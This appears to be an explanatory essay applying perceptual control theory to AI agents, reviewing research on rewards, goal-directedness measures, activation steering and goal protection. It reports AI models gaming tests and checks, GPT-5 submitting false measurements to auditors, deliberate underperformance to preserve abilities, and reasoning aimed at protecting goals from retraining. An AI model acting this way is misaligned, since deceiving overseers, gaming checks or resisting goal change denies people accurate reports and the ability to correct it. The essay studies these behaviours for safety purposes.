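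The designers also built in much of what the other programs had to learn. They chose the distance between paddle and ball as the perception to control, and they used a standard image-processing routine to find both objects on the screen. A program like DQN starts with only the images and the score, and has to learn that the ball matters. The result shows that these games are easy once someone has chosen the right perception, but Wilson said the theory does not explain how to choose it. Gulrez and Mansell also did not report a version with fewer loops, so the scores are not evidence that the nesting helped.

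The controller scored hundreds of points in Breakout, although it did not perceive the score or have points as a goal. Late in a game, with one or two bricks left, play could get stuck. The paddle kept meeting the ball, so there was no error to make the controller act differently. Gulrez and Mansell added random noise to the controller's output to break the deadlock, which usually made it lose a life.

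### Rewards and reference values

Most AI agents get their abilities from training. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program gives the agent a number, the *reward*, for what it does, and adjusts the agent's *weights*, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In perceptual control theory, calling the reward the agent's goal, as people often do, is at best a guess. A system uses its reference value while it acts, but an agent trained to play Breakout keeps playing after the program that computes its reward has stopped running.

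The closest thing to a reward in Powers's theory is an intrinsic variable. The pain of fights may make a child honest or just better at lying. Similarly, rewarding points in Breakout might produce a network that controls the distance between paddle and ball, one that controls something its designers never thought of, or one that has a large set of learned responses but no reference value. The comparison is imperfect because reorganization stops when the intrinsic error is gone, while training usually continues to push for more reward.

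An agent can still come to have goals about reward. OpenAI reports that after reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities, its models sometimes reason at length about what is being rewarded. A model can also be wrong about this. In a test where it should refuse dangerous instructions, it may realize that it is being tested yet conclude that the reward is for following every instruction. If it acts on that conclusion, it is following its own estimate of the reward rather than the actual reward.

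Gulrez and Mansell took their controller directly from Powers. The other AI researchers whose work bears on this question started elsewhere, mostly from causal modeling or the study of neural networks. Kenton, Chin and Ferreira refer to cybernetics, but no one in this second group proposes describing the results in terms of reference values. That description applies Powers's theory to their work.

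### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program and make its tests pass. Five of the 20 tests are failing, and the agent works until none are. It may have been controlling the number of failing tests, with a reference value of zero, or it may have been controlling whether the program bills customers correctly. Watching it work would not settle this, because both things improved together. As with the fugitive and the car in the mirror, someone has to disturb one without the other:

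| Disturbance | An agent that controls the test results | An agent that controls whether the program works |
|---|---|---|
| Add a billing error that no test covers, and let the agent see a wrong invoice | Leaves the error | Fixes it |
| Change a correct test so that it demands $80 tax on a $100 sale instead of $8 | Makes the program and the test agree, whichever is easier to change | Corrects the test or reports it |
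| Make the test software report success while invoices are still wrong | Stops working | Continues |

The last disturbance is the hot lamp under the thermostat's sensor.

Suppose the tester adds 20 untested errors, one at a time. If only 2 remain at the end, the agent is protecting something close to correct billing. If 17 remain, correct billing may not be its goal, or the agent may be bad at finding such errors. The tester can check by asking a fresh copy of the agent to fix the same errors. If the copy fixes 18, lack of ability does not explain why the first agent fixed only 3.

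The agent may also have left other code alone simply because the company asked for passing tests. The tester can check this by repeating the experiment with the instruction to make the program bill correctly. If the agent now repairs the untested errors, it neglected them earlier because of how the request was worded.

Unlike a rat, a language model may detect that it is in an experiment. If it identifies the planted errors as a test, it may do what it predicts the testers want, as OpenAI's observations suggest. The errors would have to look like ordinary mistakes, and the tester could never be quite sure that they did.

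Researchers already use a related precaution when AI agents do research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that try to correct faults in other models, such as complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, an agent tries to improve scores on three to five sets of test questions. The researchers then test its solution on another set that the agent has never seen, and on tests of general ability. If only the familiar scores improve, the agent has found a way to raise them without correcting the fault. This check can expose a bad solution, but it is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent that was trying to correct the fault could also find a solution that works only on familiar questions.

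### When agents satisfy the measure

Agents sometimes satisfy the measure instead of the task. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the safety organization Apollo Research, describes how the model GPT-5 would submit false measurements to auditors to avoid breaking regulations. One would expect this if the auditors' reading were the controlled variable. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than an earlier model, o3.

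Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes a less deliberate form of the problem in systems that repeatedly revise themselves to raise an overall score. If 3 patients in 100 have a condition, a program that never reports it will be right 97% of the time. A revision that finds all 3 but raises 5 false alarms will be right only 95% of the time, so a process that judges revisions by the overall score will reject it. The rarer the condition, the more likely an apparent improvement is to come from ignoring it.

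A program selected for its score need not have a high score as its goal. Selection favors whatever raises the score, as reward does in training, and the resulting program may not control any variable. Evidence that an agent has exploited a measure is therefore not by itself evidence that the measure is its goal.

Measures can also fail by rejecting good work. GLM-5.3's developers report that some checks against cheating in a coding test were so broad that they could reject valid programs. The developers removed them and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. An agent that failed one of those checks might have been doing exactly what its users wanted.

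### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to measure it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, heading right would give it only a 30% chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will head left.

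By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. For the same reason, they count a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the trained network, whose weights no longer change.

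In perceptual control theory, a system can control something without meeting Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. A thermostat controls the temperature as long as more heating means more warmth. With a heater half as strong, it runs the heater for longer, without any change of policy. The loop itself has to change only when the effect is reversed, which in Powers's theory requires reorganization. That definition therefore picks out systems that can learn or reason about the effects of their actions. A language-model agent might qualify even though its weights are fixed, because it can read that a command now does the opposite and use another one.

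MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse with two options goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to each choice:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

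A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score does not depend on whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. Any system that acts without randomness can get the highest possible score for having its own actions as a goal, so finding that a language model is directed toward the text it writes would mean little. The score also covers only the situations observed. As long as the tests and the billing improve together, the coding agent could get much the same score for either goal. The test for the controlled variable is an intervention that might separate real goals from others that happen to correlate with them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions for this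 purpose but leave it to future work.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability, much as the tester did by asking a fresh copy of the coding agent. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking imprecise measurements of each block. Suppose a random pair would be 15 centimeters tall. If a model measures well enough to build a 17-centimeter tower but builds a 16-centimeter one, its goal-directedness is one half. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job.

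Two of the tasks included disturbances. In one, the software replaced the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The best two models still did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. In the other, the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. A system that controlled the height of the tower would rebuild it, but so would one that controlled whether it had done what the prompt asked. The experiments covered only goals given in the prompt and were not designed to distinguish between these two possibilities.

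In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes. It did about equally well when they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, although each change required different moves. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But in mazes without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Moving the key during a run would test whether reaching it is a second goal. If it is, the model should follow the key.

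They also used a separate program to estimate the goal's location from the model's internal numbers, and the estimate was usually within two squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze as the program reconstructed it, so the model may often have been pursuing its goal with a faulty perception. But altering these numbers changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. An observer may be able to read a quantity from a system that the system doesn't use. The goal's location is also closer to a perception than to a reference value, since a model trying to avoid that square would have to represent it too.

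Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Someone may want to win a tennis match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time, and the possible refinements are endless. A tester can use disturbances to check them one by one. If a player who is winning comfortably starts to hurry when the match runs long, time matters to them. But the tester has to think of each refinement first, which was already a weakness of the test when applied to people. The test can objectively compare the candidate goals a tester names, but it can't give a complete description of a goal.

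### Altering a model from the inside

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through dozens of layers. Researchers can *steer* the model by adding a pattern to these numbers, such as one associated with cooking. Steering is a disturbance applied inside the system, and some models partly compensate for it.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability while steering them toward an unrelated subject. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. It restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. The other models did this less than 1% of the time. Without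 steering, none of 7,892 answers included a restart.

To find out what caused the restarts, the researchers gave the beginnings of these off-topic answers to an unsteered copy of the model. The copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a correction. In control terms, the loop can run through the model's own writing, since the model writes a sentence, reads it and changes what it writes next.

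This explains less of what happened after a restart. Researchers scored how relevant the steered model's writing was to the question. It scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after a matching stretch of on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself, so ordinary on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording or from some process inside the model.

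If this is control, it is weak, because even a loop with a gain of 1 removes half of every disturbance, and here fewer than 4 answers in 100 visibly recovered. That count leaves out any answer that returned to the topic without an explicit restart. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with restarts to 31.7%. The instruction may have strengthened a loop, or it may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely.

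In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) fed artificial activations into several models and found that these became more like natural ones as they passed through successive layers. They attribute this recovery to passive dynamics and compare it to a dead trout, whose shape can carry it upstream in turbulent water. Like the weight on a spring, the trout has no reference value.

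Steering can also push activations into a different basin, much as a ball pushed over a ridge rolls into the next valley and stays there. A control loop would have kept pushing the ball back. Steering at a single position in the text was enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. For each new word, activations move only forward through the layers. Later layers can cancel part of a change but cannot send a correction back to the layer where it began, so a full loop has to go through the text the model writes and then reads.

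### Set points and maximization

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the furnace off when the room gets too warm, whereas a machine that maximized the temperature would never turn it off. A tester can tell a control system from a maximizer by pushing the variable past the suspected reference value. Suppose an agent has to keep 50 units of food in store and someone gives it 30 more. A control system should stop gathering until the store falls back to 50, while a maximizer will keep gathering.

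Whether a system acts like a thermostat or a maximizer depends on its target, not its machinery. A thermostat set to 1,000°C runs the furnace all the time, as a maximizer would, and a machine that maximizes a score acts like a thermostat if the score peaks at 20°C.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how language models handle such targets over long runs. Some tasks required homeostasis, with a target value for each quantity. Others required balancing several quantities, each of which was always better in larger amounts. The models sometimes switched to pursuing a single quantity without limit. The switch happened at different times in different runs, but their behavior afterward usually followed a typical pattern. In an online summary, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta called it strange that a problem familiar from reinforcement learning also appears in language models.

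Runaway behavior may come from repetition rather than from the model starting to maximize. Everitt and colleagues noticed that language models can get stuck when they have to give the same output many times. A model that has gathered food for 30 turns may gather more on the next turn mainly because that continues the pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could wait for the runaway to begin, then switch which command gathers food and tell the model about the change. A maximizer would use the new command, but a model that was only repeating itself would keep using the old one.

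A set point limits what a system aims for but not how hard it will work to get there, as with the two machines in the shared room. Two AI agents with modest but incompatible targets for the same price or account could waste resources in much the same way. Designers would therefore also have to limit the resources each agent may use.

### Where an agent's goals are

A language-model agent could have a reference value in its prompt, in its weights or in the program that runs it. It is easiest to find in the program. If the program runs the tests after each attempt and runs the model again until no test fails, it contains a perception (the number of failing tests), a reference value of zero and a comparison between the two. The whole agent then controls the number of failing tests, whatever the model is doing. If a tester changes the program to stop at two failures, and the agent stops there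 too, the reference value was in the program.

A prompt works less directly. Apollo Research found that the goals stated at the start of GPT-5's instructions strongly influenced whether it behaved deceptively. But a prompt reaches the model as text, like everything else it reads. It is more like an order to a soldier than the dial on a thermostat, because it has an effect only if training has made the model act on instructions. The weights of such a model would contain something like a higher goal of following the prompt. The maze player's attraction to useless keys also seems to come from its weights, since nothing in the prompt gave the key any value.

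Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that most current agents start working only in response to a request, an event or a schedule. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target that is already active, but not how it decides which of several possible targets to attend to. Powers would assign that decision to a higher loop, but someone would still have to show how such a loop works, as with his levels for programs and principles.

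### Protecting a goal from change

If someone turns a thermostat down from 20 to 15°C, the furnace stays off until the room has cooled, and the thermostat does nothing to restore the old setting. A control loop opposes disturbances only to what it perceives, and it does not perceive its own reference value. Perceptual control theory therefore gives no reason to think that every system with a goal will defend that goal.

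An agent that plans ahead, by contrast, can have a reason to protect its goal. Suppose it has to keep a house at 20°C next week and foresees that someone will turn down the dial tomorrow. It then has a reason to guard the dial, just as it has a reason to order fuel. It is controlling a prediction of next week's temperature, and turning down the dial is one of the things that could disturb that prediction. The agent would not need a separate loop to protect the goal for its own sake, but it would have to perceive the goal, or whatever stores it, and be able to affect what happens to it.

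In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. A model might also try to protect the goal itself. For example, during training it might reason that its answers will shape future models, and look for answers that would preserve a goal it believes its developers want. The same reasoning could just as easily preserve a bad goal.

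Such reasoning would contain a representation of future models' goals and a belief that present actions affect them, both of which a goal-protecting loop needs. It would not show that the loop exists, because a model can write about protecting a goal without acting differently. A tester could tell the model in some runs that training will make future models less honest if it gives a certain answer, in others that the same answer will make them more honest, and in others that its answers will not affect training. If the model is protecting honesty, its answers should reverse between the first two conditions and show no such adjustment in the third.

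Even when a model's goals are good, protecting them from change reduces people's control over it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it, and they argue that people are in control only if they can also set new goals later. If a model successfully protected the goals its developers gave it, they would lose some of that control, because they couldn't replace those goals if they changed their minds.
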